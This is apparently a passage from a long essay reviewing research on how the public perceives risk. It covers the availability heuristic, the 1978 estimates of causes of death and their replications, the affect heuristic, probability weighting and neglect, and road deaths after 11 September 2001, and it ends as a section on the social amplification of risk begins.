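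Most opinions probably combine misjudgment with different standards, and experiments do not easily separate the two. Pacific Standard's *A Majority of Americans Oppose Nuclear Power* describes a study in which people supported more nuclear power when they saw figures for its calculated risk without knowing which technology the figures described. Knowing the technology may have triggered a fear that the figures did not justify, as Sunstein would expect. It may also have reminded people of things the figures left out, or given them a reason to doubt the figures.

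### When the main danger is a disaster that has not happened

Some hazards kill nobody in most years but could kill a great many people in one. The death toll in a typical year is a poor measure of their danger because it leaves out the rare disaster. A record without disasters is also weak evidence of how dangerous they are. A hazard with a 1% chance of disaster each year has about a 60% chance of going fifty years without one, while a hazard with a one-in-a-million chance each year is almost certain to. Both would probably have the same record, though the first is ten thousand times as likely to produce a disaster next year.

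Sunstein's approach does not imply that such a hazard is safe. A proper cost-benefit analysis multiplies the loss by its probability, so it can justify large precautions against something that has never happened. But it needs a probability. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic and colleagues quote John Holdren, a critic of nuclear power, who thought it impossible in principle to support accident probabilities between one in ten thousand and one in a billion per reactor per year, because a serious error in the analysis was much more likely than that.

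Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analysis puts the probability of a disaster at one in a million a year, but there is a 1% chance that the analysts have missed something important, in which case the true probability is one in a thousand. The overall probability is then about 11 in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Holdren's objection therefore means that officials do not have a known "actual risk" to compare with perceived risk. It does not show that the public's fear is accurate, since the size of the possible mistake is itself a guess.

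In Slovic's view, people may reasonably give a disaster more weight than the same number of deaths spread over many years. Ten thousand deaths in one city in a week would overwhelm its hospitals and could destroy the community, which ten thousand scattered deaths would not. If a disaster left no survivors, there would be no later years over which to average the deaths. Catastrophic potential is therefore part of the risk itself, and someone who counts it is not necessarily overestimating the danger. But an aversion to mass death bears only on how bad the disaster would be, and the case for precautions still depends on how likely it is.

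On Kahan's reading, public alarm is less useful as a warning. He argues that an activity's social meaning is unlikely to vary systematically with how dangerous it is. If he is right, we could learn a lot about a group's values from its fear of an unprecedented disaster, but little about the disaster's probability. The same would be true of another group's calm. With no past disasters to correct them, both groups could stay wrong for a long time.

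## Do people overestimate rare and vivid causes of death?

Sunstein argues for following the experts partly because he thinks people don't know which hazards kill many and which kill few. "In fact, they make huge blunders," he wrote. Much of the evidence for this comes from experiments that Slovic's group published in 1978, and the usual explanation for the results is the availability heuristic. People's estimates in those experiments were often far from the official figures, but it is much less clear that fear or vividness was the reason.

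### The availability heuristic

*Availability* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973) introduced the idea that people judge how common something is by how easily instances come to mind. For example, someone might estimate the local divorce rate by thinking of divorces among their acquaintances. A sense of how easily they could recall cases is enough, even if they don't actually recall any. In one study, participants had seven seconds to estimate how many items in a category, such as flowers or Russian novelists, they could list in two minutes. Their average estimates for the categories had a correlation of 0.93 with the numbers that other participants actually listed.

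The shortcut usually works because common things tend to be easier to remember than rare ones. It fails when something other than frequency makes examples easy to recall. Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five letters, including K and R, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people judged most of them to be more common in first place. Tversky and Kahneman thought this was because words that start with K are easier to think of than words with K in the middle.

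Newspapers report tornado deaths and mostly ignore deaths from diabetes. If people judge the frequency of deaths by availability, they should overestimate deaths from tornadoes and underestimate deaths from diabetes.

### The 1978 experiments

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked people about 41 causes of death in the United States. These included botulism, which killed about two people a year, and heart disease, which killed about 738,000.

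In the first experiment, college students and members of the League of Women Voters compared 106 pairs of causes of death. They said which cause in each pair was more likely to kill a randomly chosen person, and how many times more likely. The students chose the right cause 71% of the time and the League members 77%. Guessing would give 50%. Both groups' estimates of how many times more likely were much less accurate. Motor vehicle accidents killed about 1.5 times as many people as diabetes, but the students' average answer was about 350 times as many.

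In another experiment, 74 people recruited through an advertisement in the University of Oregon's newspaper estimated the number of deaths directly. The researchers told 40 of them that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 people a year, and the other 34 that electrocution killed 1,000. Both figures were roughly correct. Each group then estimated the deaths from the other 40 causes.

The researchers averaged the answers with a geometric mean, an average on a logarithmic scale that limits the influence of a few enormous answers. For example, the geometric mean of 10 and 1,000 is 100, while their ordinary mean is 505. The table shows some of the results.

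| Cause of death | Actual deaths per year | Average estimate (told 50,000 motor vehicle deaths) | Average estimate (told 1,000 electrocutions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 88 |
| Whooping cough | 15 | 171 | 51 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 463 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 | 64 |
| Flood | 205 | 863 | 627 |
| Infectious hepatitis | 677 | 907 | 328 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 333 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 3,691 |
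| Suicide | 24,600 | 6,675 | 3,280 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 1,019 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 4,737 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 21,503 |

Lichtenstein and colleagues identified two biases. The "primary bias" was that people generally overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones, which compressed the range of their estimates. Heart disease killed about 369,000 times as many people as botulism, but in the group that was told about motor vehicle deaths, the average estimates differed by a factor of only about 70. That group generally overestimated causes that killed fewer than about 800 people a year and underestimated those that killed more.

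The "secondary bias" was that people gave some causes higher estimates than others that were about equally common. To measure it, the researchers fitted a curve showing the typical estimate for each true frequency, then checked which causes were above or below it. Homicide, tornadoes, floods and cancer were above the curve, while asthma, diabetes, stroke and heart disease were below. The researchers described the causes above the curve as "sensational events" and those below as "undramatic, quiet killers".

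This second result is the source of the common claim that people overestimate dramatic deaths, but it doesn't show that they do, because an estimate can be above the curve and still be too low. The first group's estimate for homicide was about twice as high as the curve predicted, yet both groups' estimates were less than half the true figure. People underestimated homicide, but by less than they underestimated other causes of similar size. Lightning was well below the curve, though the first group's estimate was slightly too high.

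To see whether the news could explain the pattern, the researchers checked the local newspaper, the Eugene *Register-Guard*, for alternate months of 1975. It reported 278 deaths from homicide and 29 from suicide. Homicide was 23% less frequent than suicide, but the newspaper gave it about 15 times as much space. It reported no deaths from diabetes or breast cancer. Both groups in the estimation experiment thought that homicide killed more people than suicide.

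Slovic and colleagues later reported a similar comparison with two newspapers on opposite coasts. Among causes with the same true frequency, people gave higher estimates for those the papers reported more often, with correlations of 0.89 and 0.85. They warned that this did not prove the news had distorted people's judgments, because newspapers may also print what their readers already think is important.

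Another possible explanation is that the students were young, so they probably knew few people who had died of a stroke and more who had died in car accidents. People may also have confused how often a condition kills those who have it with how many deaths it causes overall. Asthma kills only a small share of the people who have it, but it is so common that it killed about nine times as many Americans as floods did, yet both groups estimated that floods killed more.

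Finally, Lichtenstein and colleagues tested whether a warning would help. They showed participants earlier answers that were badly wrong and asked them to do better. Some also read an explanation of how news coverage and vivid memories could have caused the errors. On average, 54% of those who read it moved closer to the truth on a given pair, compared with 52% of those who did not. The bias may be hard to overcome. People may also have lacked the information to correct their answers, since knowing that diabetes is undramatic doesn't tell them how many people die of it.

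### How uncertainty compresses estimates

The primary bias can arise without fear or differences in vividness. Suppose someone knows that the causes on a list kill between 10 and 1,000,000 people a year, but knows only roughly where each one belongs. On a logarithmic scale the middle of this range is about 3,200, which is roughly 316 times the lowest figure and 1/316 of the highest. When people are unsure of a figure, it makes sense for them to shift their estimate towards the middle, because this reduces their average error.

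Suppose someone shifts every estimate halfway to the middle of the list on a logarithmic scale. A cause that kills 10 people then gets an estimate of about 180, which is 18 times too high, and one that kills 1,000,000 gets about 56,000, which is 18 times too low. The same pattern would appear if the list contained the populations of towns. In the 1978 data, people overestimated deaths from whooping cough, which is not an especially sensational way to die, as well as deaths from tornadoes.

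Other results from 1978 fit this explanation. The researchers also asked people to compare how often different words appear in English and how many people work in different occupations. People began to underestimate the ratio between two causes of death once the true ratio exceeded about 50 to 1. They began to do so only at 1,000 to 1 for occupations, and never did so for words. People see thousands of words a day but learn of relatively few deaths, so they should be most uncertain about deaths. The results for words also suggest that compression isn't simply a reluctance to use large numbers.

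Participants' estimates also depended on the figure they were given at the start. The group given the figure of 50,000 motor vehicle deaths made higher estimates than the other group for 34 of the 41 causes. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggested that people start from the given figure and don't adjust far enough away from it, which psychologists call anchoring. For hepatitis, one group's average was too high and the other's was too low, so the same experiment could suggest either that people overestimate deaths from the disease or that they underestimate them.

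Hakes and Viscusi (2004), in *Dead Reckoning*, found similar compression in a larger and more varied sample. In 1998 they surveyed 493 adults in Phoenix, Arizona, about 23 causes of death, after telling them that car accidents had killed 47,000 people in 1990. Respondents tended to overestimate causes that killed fewer than about 1,500 people a year and underestimate those that killed more. Near the middle of the list, estimates rose by only about 0.5% for each 1% rise in actual deaths, close to the halfway shift in the example above.

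Better-educated people gave less compressed estimates. Heart disease killed 720,000 Americans in 1993. College graduates estimated about 83,000 deaths on average, and everyone else about 28,000. We would expect this difference if compression comes from a lack of information.

Respondents switched from overestimating to underestimating deaths at a toll of about 1,500 in the Phoenix sample, 800 in one of the 1978 groups and roughly 250 in the other, so there is no fixed death toll below which people overestimate a danger. The conclusion can also depend on which average is used. The Phoenix sample's geometric mean estimate for heart disease deaths was about 42,000, but a few respondents gave such large numbers that the ordinary mean was 748,000, slightly above the true figure.

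Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser made the statistical point in another way in *Judgments of Risk Frequencies* (2005). They gave the 1978 list to 45 students in Berlin, who showed the familiar pattern of overestimating rare causes of death and underestimating common ones. But when the researchers started from the students' estimates and looked up the true figures, the bias reversed. On average, causes that the students had estimated as rare were more common than they had said, and causes that they had estimated as common were rarer.

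Both results can be true because of regression to the mean, which occurs whenever two measurements are imperfectly correlated. Very tall parents tend to have children who are less exceptionally tall, and the same holds for the parents of very tall children. Similarly, estimates for the rarest causes of death tend to be less extreme than the true figures, but if we select the causes with the lowest estimates, the true figures tend to be less extreme than the estimates.

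Regression did not fully explain the German data, since the two patterns were not perfect mirror images. Hertwig and colleagues suggest that people may also avoid very large numbers, or may sensibly shift uncertain estimates towards the middle. Despite the reversal, someone who thinks that botulism kills hundreds of people a year is still wrong. But such errors are weak evidence of fear, because people make them about dull causes of death too. Compression could also raise forecasts of human extinction, if the true probability is very low.

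### Do dramatic deaths get an extra boost?

People gave homicide a higher estimate than diabetes, even though diabetes killed about twice as many people. Compression cannot explain this, so we need the secondary bias to account for it. For decades, almost all the evidence for that bias came from the 1978 study, which did not test it statistically.

Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, searched the 816 articles that had cited the study and found two replications that measured both people's estimates and media coverage. One was the German study, and the other was a study of 85 participants in Switzerland that Pachur and two colleagues published in 2012. Pachur classified 22 of the causes as dramatic (including homicide, tornadoes and cancer) and 17 as undramatic (including diabetes, stroke and asthma). He also asked 250 Americans to rate how dramatic each cause was.

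He then ranked the causes in each dataset by actual deaths, by media coverage and by people's estimates. If a cause was 30th in actual deaths but 10th in coverage, for example, the media over-represented it. Comparing the ranking by people's estimates with the ranking by actual deaths shows whether people ranked dramatic causes too high.

Dramatic causes received too much coverage in all three datasets. After Pachur adjusted for how common the causes were, the pooled difference in coverage between dramatic and undramatic causes was equivalent to about ten places in a list of 41. The difference in people's estimates was only about one place.

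Pachur measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. Here, values above 1 favour a difference between dramatic and undramatic causes, and values below 1 favour no difference. For media coverage, the pooled Bayes factor was about 2,430, overwhelming evidence of a difference. For people's estimates, the Bayes factor was 8.2 in the 1978 data but 0.22 in each of the replications. The pooled figure for the estimates was 0.14, so the data were about seven times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one.

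Pachur's classification may have exaggerated the bias in the 1978 data, because he based it on remarks in the original article and a companion paper, some of which called causes sensational while listing them as the most overestimated. The independent ratings of drama are a fairer test. With those ratings, the Bayes factor for the 1978 data was 6.2, so the effect there doesn't seem to be just a product of the classification, but there was no effect in the replications.

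Across all the causes of death in the Phoenix survey, Pachur found moderate evidence against the idea that people generally overestimate dramatic deaths. Individual comparisons can suggest that they do. For example, respondents thought gun accidents killed more people than accidental falls, though falls killed almost nine times as many. But the same respondents estimated about 23,000 homicides, close to the true figure of 24,614.

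The evidence from all available studies is less clear. Pachur also analysed eight datasets that had estimates of deaths but no measure of media coverage. For all 11 datasets together, the Bayes factor was 0.40, which weakly favours no difference but is too close to 1 to be conclusive. With the ratings of drama, the estimated effect was small but probably above zero, although the Bayes factor of 0.67 was again inconclusive. People may overestimate dramatic deaths a little, but far less than the media overreport them.

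### Friends and family, or the news?

If people don't simply repeat what they see in the news, they must get their estimates from somewhere else. Hertwig and colleagues compared four possibilities:

- People recall deaths among their family, friends and acquaintances, and judge the cause with more cases to be more common.
- People rely on how easily a cause comes to mind. The researchers measured this by counting mentions in a large archive of German newspapers and, in a second study, by timing how quickly people recognised a disease's name.
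- People keep a roughly accurate record of how often each cause occurs, but their estimates shift towards the average.
- People know only how common a whole category is, such as diseases or natural hazards, and give every member of it a similar estimate.

The first two are versions of the availability heuristic. Tversky and Kahneman did not make clear whether people count the cases they recall or rely on how easy recalling them feels.

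The researchers tested the four explanations on about 30,000 choices between pairs of risks, using the original list and lists of cancers and infectious diseases. The shifted record and recall from people's social circles predicted the choices about equally well, and better overall than the other two. Newspaper mentions predicted choices poorly for infections and the original list but well for cancers, so the news may still matter for some kinds of risk.

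Pachur's analysis of the three datasets gave a similar result. The number of cases in people's social circles predicted their estimates after he allowed for media coverage and actual deaths, with a Bayes factor of about 120. Media coverage predicted estimates only in the 1978 data, and the pooled Bayes factor of 0.17 was evidence against a link.

This is consistent with the availability heuristic, since someone who thinks of three relatives with heart disease is still judging by the cases that come to mind. It suggests that people give less weight to cases from the news than to cases among people they know. That would often be sensible, because the news reflects editors' choices about what to report, which don't affect the deaths in a reader's own family. In the German study, the ranking of cancers by the cases people could recall correlated at 0.61 with their ranking by true frequency, compared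 with 0.44 for the ranking by newspaper mentions. For infections, the correlations were 0.43 and 0.23. On the original list, they were nearly equal, at 0.77 for recall and 0.74 for newspaper mentions.

Pachur's ranks show only whether people put causes of death in the right order. If everyone's estimate of tornado deaths doubled without overtaking the next cause on the list, the ranks would not change. They are therefore a poor test of whether people overestimate the number of deaths, though they did detect the bias in the 1978 data and in the media.

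The analysis also used averages, which could hide a minority of people whose estimates follow the news closely. The individual answers the original researchers collected are no longer available, but the German and Swiss studies found similar patterns when they analysed participants individually. News coverage might also make people more worried about a hazard without changing how many deaths they think it causes.

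The most important limitation is that the causes were familiar. Lichtenstein and colleagues chose causes with annual statistics and left out obscure ones, so participants had usually heard of them and often knew someone affected. Personal experience helps much less with rare dangers. In one of the German experiments, participants recalled more cases of one disease than the other among people they knew in only 24% of pairs. In most of the other pairs, they could not recall a case of either disease.

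### Events that have never happened

When something has never happened, people have no cases of it to recall. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people can still use availability by imagining how the event might come about. For example, someone may judge a politician's chance of losing an election by thinking of ways the politician could lose support. The easier it is to imagine how an event could happen, the more probable it seems.

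Slovic and colleagues saw this in the 1970s debate about recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different organisms. Leading researchers had drawn attention to a remote risk that newly created organisms might cause contamination. According to a 1978 account that Slovic and colleagues quote, people at first praised the scientists for their sense of responsibility. Then the debate became heated, and the scariest scenarios got the most publicity. Many participants forgot that the dangers were hypothetical, and the scientists who had raised the issue came to be seen as villains.

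Slovic and colleagues concluded that merely discussing an unlikely hazard can make it seem riskier, whatever the evidence shows. They suggest that even reassurance could have this effect. If an engineer listed the ways nuclear waste could escape from a salt bed and explained why each is improbable, the audience might instead realise how many things could go wrong.

But the DNA debate is weak evidence that people overestimated the probability of a disaster. Slovic and colleagues describe publicity and anger, but give no estimates from the public before or after the scenarios spread. Some people may have thought an accident very unlikely but still not worth risking. Others may have had good reason to raise their estimates, since hearing about a new way for something to go wrong can be informative. Availability leads to a mistake only if people raise their estimates by more than that information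 justifies.

The same heuristic can make people complacent. Slovic and colleagues cite the geographer Robert Kates, who studied people living on flood plains in the early 1960s and found that they tended to treat recent floods as the worst they needed to worry about. He blamed the "inability of individuals to conceptualize floods that have never occurred".

An experiment by Slovic's group showed how easily people overlook possibilities that nobody mentions. Students saw a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start and estimated how many failures each reason caused. Those who saw the full diagram attributed about 8% of failures to "all other problems". Another group saw a diagram with three branches missing, including the starting system and the ignition. To account for the missing branches, they should have attributed about 47% of failures to "other", but they attributed only about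 twice as many as the first group did. In a second experiment, people who saw an incomplete diagram also thought the car was less likely to fail to start.

Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected in 1978 that the biases they had found would also affect judgments about recombinant DNA and nuclear waste, perhaps more strongly. But that was a guess based on familiar causes of death, and the bias towards dramatic causes has not held up well even for those. People may overestimate the chance of an unprecedented disaster happening in the one way they have heard described, and give too little weight to all the ways they haven't, so their estimate of the total risk could be too high or too low.

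## What does fear do to the sense of probability?

The availability heuristic is about what people can recall or imagine. Slovic and his colleagues came to think that people also often judge a hazard by the good or bad feeling it evokes, a shortcut they called the affect heuristic, after the psychologists' word for such feelings. If so, fear could make a hazard seem riskier than it is, or change how much weight people give to a probability they already know.

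### Risk and benefit

The idea came from a puzzling pattern in the psychometric surveys, where people tended to see less risk in a hazard the more benefit they saw in it. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) points out that risk and benefit should rise together in the real world, because society would probably ban anything that was very risky and brought little benefit. The paper proposes that people derive both judgments from one overall feeling, so someone who dislikes pesticides rates their risk as high and their benefit as low without working out either.

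Gregory and Mendelsohn gave an explanation that relies less on emotion, which is that a risk rating is partly a judgment of net harm. Finucane and colleagues ran two experiments to try to separate the two explanations.

In the first, 54 Australian psychology students rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars and chemical plants. About half could take as long as they liked. The others had 5.2 seconds per item, shown on a clock. If people rely on feelings when they have no time to think, the link between low risk and high benefit should be stronger under time pressure. With two extreme items left out, the average correlation between risk and benefit within a person's ratings was −0.45 with the time limit and −0.33 without it. The difference was in the predicted direction but only borderline significant, even on a test that looked only for a change in that direction. The contrast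 was clearer when comparing different people's ratings of the same item, where the correlations averaged −0.37 with the limit and −0.12 without it.

The second experiment tested whether information about risks would change ratings of benefits, and vice versa. In it, 213 Oregon students read a short text about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. Each student read only that the risks were high, that the risks were low, that the benefits were high or that the benefits were low. After reading that nuclear power had a good safety record, students lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.5 to 6.6 on a ten-point scale. They also raised their average rating of its benefit from 5.3 to 6.0, though the text did not mention benefits.

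The texts changed the rating they were meant to change in only half of all cases. In those cases, the other rating moved in the predicted direction 45% of the time, stayed the same 31% and moved in the opposite direction 23%.

*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Three of the four predictions held. People who read that the risks were high lowered their ratings of benefit by about 1.0 point, and those who read that the risks were low raised them by about 0.7. Reading that the benefits were high lowered ratings of risk by about 0.6. But reading that the benefits were low did not make a technology seem riskier. In the original experiment, this prediction had also failed for nuclear power and food preservatives.

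The replication did not retest time pressure, so the evidence on this still comes from 54 students. It also did not show that feelings cause the link. People may take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good", as Efendic and colleagues acknowledge. They might also reason that an industry with a good safety record is well run and therefore useful. The two studies show that information about either the risks or the benefits of a technology changes opinions about the other. Neither study asked participants for a probability, so they don't show whether dislike of a technology makes people overestimate the chance of an accident.

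### From stated odds to decision weights

Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky introduced in 1979, is the standard description of how people respond to stated odds. In the theory, people choose as if they multiplied the value of each outcome by a decision weight, which can differ from the outcome's probability. The patterns of choice behind the theory have held up well. IPS News' *the science behind human irrationality just passed a huge test* (2020) reports that researchers put the original questions to more than 4,000 people in 19 countries and found the same tendencies on 16 of the 17 questions.

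In *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992), Tversky and Kahneman gave a formula for the weight w of a probability p:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

The parameter γ (gamma) controls the distortion. When it is 1, the weight equals the probability. When it is below 1, the curve is steep near zero, flatter in the middle and steep again near certainty. Tversky and Kahneman estimated γ from the choices of 25 graduate students and got 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses.

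A stated 1% chance of a loss gets a weight of about 4%. With p = 0.01, p^0.69 is 0.0417 and (1 − p)^0.69 is 0.9931. Their sum is 1.0348, which becomes 1.0508 when raised to the power 1/0.69, and dividing 0.0417 by 1.0508 gives 0.0397. By the same formula, a 10% chance gets a weight of about 17%, and a 99% chance about 95%.

This is overweighting, not overestimation. The curve comes from gambles for moderate sums of money, however, which few people dread.

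### Kisses and electric shocks

Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) proposed in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* that strong feelings bend the curve further. Someone who imagines a painful shock probably pictures much the same thing whether its chance is 10% or 60%, so their fear hardly changes between those points. But moving from impossible to possible gives them something to fear, and moving from almost certain to certain takes away their last hope. The curve should therefore jump at both ends and be nearly flat between them.

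In their best-known experiment, the typical participant would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock and $10 to avoid a 99% chance. When the threat was losing $20, the amounts were about $1 and $18. Making the harm 99 times as likely raised the amount participants would pay by less than half for the shock, but multiplied it by about 18 for the money.

Paying $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a shock may be less foolish than it looks. *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) distinguishes the fear people feel while facing a risk from the emotions they expect to feel if the harm occurs. Someone waiting for a possible shock feels fear even if the shock never comes, and might reasonably pay to avoid that fear.

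In another of the experiments, forty people chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. When both were certain, 35% chose the kiss. When each had only a 1% chance, 70% did, which suggests that the low odds reduced the appeal of the money more than that of the kiss. But Klein and colleagues (2018) could not reproduce the result with 7,218 participants in *Many Labs 2*, a project that repeated well-known psychology experiments around the world. They found that 51% chose the kiss when it was certain and 47% when it was unlikely, a small difference in the opposite direction.

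That failure is serious because the replication was about 180 times as large as the original. Klein and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with shocks, so their result does not settle what happens with fear. But the shock result came from the same short paper, and it needs better support than frequent citation.

### Do people ignore probability or distort it?

Sunstein made the strongest claim about fear and probability in *Probability Neglect* (2002). He argued that when a danger arouses strong emotion, people focus on how bad the outcome would be and pay little or no attention to its likelihood. In his view, the mere possibility of the outcome is enough to make them demand protection.

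Part of his evidence was the shock experiment. He also asked law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk caused by arsenic in drinking water. The risk was one in a million for some students and one in 100,000 for others, and some in each group also read a gruesome description of the cancer. The median payment was $25 for the smaller risk and $100 for the larger among students who didn't read the description, and $100 for both risks among those who did. The sample was small, and the students who didn't read the description also partly neglected probability, since their median payment was only four times as high for ten times the risk.

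Sunstein also cited public alarms, such as the one over Love Canal, a New York State neighbourhood built beside buried chemical waste. Residents remained anxious after studies found little evidence of harm to health. The case is hard to interpret because residents may have distrusted the studies, and so disputed the probability of harm rather than neglected it.

Researchers have since tested in the laboratory whether people leave probability out of a decision or use a distorted version of it. In *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*, Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014) first asked each participant what they would pay to avoid various side effects of a medicine. Suppose someone would pay 20 Swiss francs to avoid fever and 25 to avoid insomnia. In one task, that person chose between a drug with a 15% chance of causing fever and another with a 10% chance of causing insomnia. In a matching task,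 they chose between a 15% chance of losing 20 francs and a 10% chance of losing 25. The two choices are the same by the person's own valuations, so the answers should match.

In the first study, participants switched their choice between the matching problems 46% of the time. The researchers then checked whether each person's choices fitted better with multiplying losses by their probabilities or with the minimax rule, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is less bad, whatever the odds. In a later study with 96 students, the multiplying strategy fitted 73% of them when they chose between money losses but only 20% when they chose between drugs. Minimax fitted 21% for money and 76% for drugs.

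That study also hid the information behind boxes on a screen and counted how often participants clicked to open them. In the money problems, participants looked at outcomes and probabilities equally often, about 5.5 times each. In the drug problems, they looked at outcomes 4.5 times and at probabilities 4.0 times, which suggests that they had not stopped caring about probability altogether.

The comparison was also a little unfair because it tested minimax against exact multiplication, so someone who considered probability but distorted it heavily might look like a minimax user. Suter, Pachur and Hertwig (2015), in *How Affect Shapes Risky Choice*, therefore gave 82 students many more problems and compared minimax with prospect theory, which allows for distortion. For money, prospect theory described 95% of participants best and minimax described none. For side effects, prospect theory described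 29% best and minimax 31%, while neither described the choices of the remaining 40% better than chance.

These figures come from the half of the students who saw only the names of the side effects. The others also saw the amount they had said they would pay to avoid each one. This tested an objection by McGraw and colleagues, who had suggested that people multiply more readily when an outcome is already a number. Adding the amounts made no clear difference to the choices.

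Suter and colleagues used a version of the weighting formula with a second parameter, δ (delta), which raises or lowers the whole curve:

w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

For participants who saw only the names of the side effects, γ averaged 0.49 for money and 0.34 for side effects, and δ averaged 1.72 for money and 5.58 for side effects. The table shows the weights these averages imply, next to those from the 1992 formula.

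| Stated chance of a loss | Weight, 1992 formula | Weight for money losses (Suter and colleagues) | Weight for side effects (Suter and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 15% | 54% |
| 10% | 17% | 37% | 73% |
| 50% | 45% | 63% | 85% |
| 99% | 95% | 94% | 96% |

We should not take the 54% literally, because each option in these problems had only one bad outcome. The choices are therefore better evidence of the ratios between weights than of their absolute size. The ratios still show the flattening, since a 10% chance got about 2.4 times the weight of a 1% chance when the loss was money, but only about 1.3 times when it was a side effect.

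It is less certain that feelings caused the difference. Participants expected the side effects to upset them only slightly more than the matching money losses, with average ratings of 6.3 and 5.7 on a ten-point scale. Such a small gap seems unlikely to have caused such a large change in behaviour, and illness differs from money in other ways. However, the flattening also appeared within each type of problem, which supports the explanation based on feelings. Among money losses alone, γ was 0.42 for the less upsetting ones and 0.23 for the more upsetting ones. But the more upsetting losses were also much larger, so their size could explain the difference instead.

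The laboratory evidence supports a weaker claim than Sunstein's. When the stakes are unpleasant and personal, people become less sensitive to probability. Some choose as if they ignored it, but most do not clearly do so. The participants were mostly students making hypothetical choices about things like fever and insomnia, so the studies did not test how people choose when they are terrified.

### Driving after 11 September 2001

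The attacks of 11 September 2001 provided a test in which the fear and its consequences were real. Slovic and Weber (2002), in *Perception of Risk Posed by Extreme Events*, expected the attacks to score extremely high on both dread and unknown risk, though they knew of no survey that had measured this. Many Americans stopped flying for a time, and any who drove instead chose a more dangerous way to travel.

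The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated how many people died because they drove instead of flying after the September 11 attacks. In *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004), he compared the number of fatal crashes in the last three months of 2001 with the average for the same months of the previous five years. All three months were above average, and he estimated 353 extra deaths, more than the number of passengers and crew killed on the four hijacked planes. Traffic had also grown, most of all on rural interstate highways, where we would expect people to drive if they were avoiding long flights. In a 2006 article, he extended the comparison to a full year and estimated about 1,500 extra deaths.

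Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2009), in *Driving Fatalities After 9/11*, used much the same records as Gigerenzer. After adjusting for trends, weather and other influences, they estimated 327 extra deaths a month in late 2001, nearly three times his rate for the same period. They thought the eventual total might be as high as 2,300.

Su and colleagues disputed the cause in *Driving Under the Influence (of Stress)* (2009). They found that the rise in deaths was concentrated in the Northeast, the region nearest to most of the destruction, where fatal crashes involving citations for alcohol or drugs also rose. They suggested that stress had made people drive worse, which could explain the deaths even if nobody had switched from flying to driving. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer replied in 2012 by comparing states. They found that driving had increased more where people had better access to highways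 and cars, and that traffic deaths had increased more in the states where driving had increased more.

A rough calculation suggests that switching from planes to cars cannot explain the larger estimates. American roads had about 1.5 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2001, and passengers had flown about 500 billion miles on domestic flights in the year before the attacks. If a fifth of that travel had moved to the roads for three months, with one person in each car, it would have added about 25 billion miles of driving and 375 deaths. With two people in each car, it would have added about 190 deaths. Gigerenzer's estimate of 353 is therefore near the upper limit of what switching could produce, and 327 a month is well above it. Switching could have caused 1,500 deaths in a year only if a fifth of domestic air travel had moved to the roads for the whole year, with one person in each car,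 and flying did not fall by that much for that long.

Some people very probably died because they drove instead of flying, but there may have been only a few hundred or fewer. The road deaths don't show why people chose to drive. Some may have been avoiding airport queues or had their flights cancelled. Those who were afraid had just learned of a new kind of attack and could not know whether more would follow. With hindsight they overestimated the danger of flying, but they were not neglecting a known probability, because nobody had a reliable estimate of the danger in October 2001.

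### One in a million and one in ten

People usually cite probability neglect to explain exaggerated fear, and it can have that effect. If the possibility of a horrible outcome is enough to frighten someone, a one-in-a-million risk can seem as urgent as a much larger one. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 formula would give a one-in-a-million loss about 72 times its proper weight, but this is an extrapolation, because their gambles included no probabilities below 1%. In 1979 they had written that people either overweight very unlikely events or ignore them. People who learn the odds from experience often give rare events too little weight.

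The same insensitivity can also make people too calm. In the shock experiment, people offered $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a shock and $10 to avoid a 99% chance. If $7 was the right price, avoiding the 99% chance was worth about $690, and the people who offered $10 were far too relaxed. If $10 was right, avoiding the 1% chance was worth about 10 cents, and the people who offered $7 were far too frightened. At least one price was out of proportion to the risk, but the experiment doesn't show which.

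This matters most for precautions that reduce a danger without removing it. Suppose a safety measure cuts the chance of a disaster from 10% to 1%. In terms of probability alone, it achieves nine-tenths of what eliminating the danger would. On the side-effects curve in the table, the weight falls only from 73% to 54%, so the measure would seem to achieve about a quarter. Someone who felt equally afraid at 10% and at 1% would see no point in paying for it.

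## How do media and institutions enlarge or shrink a danger?

The experiments on fear and probability mostly tested people one at a time, often with the odds in front of them. Outside the laboratory, people learn about most hazards from the news, officials or neighbours, and everyone who passes the information on leaves some of it out. Kasperson, Renn, Slovic and colleagues (1988) tried to describe this whole process in *The Social Amplification of Risk*. They asked why some hazards that experts rate as minor cause great public concern and heavy economic losses, while some serious and well-documented ones attract little interest.

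### From an event to a public response

The group borrowed the word "amplification" from communications theory, where it covers both strengthening and weakening a signal as it travels from source to receiver. Most people use the word only for strengthening, and researchers usually call weakening "attenuation".

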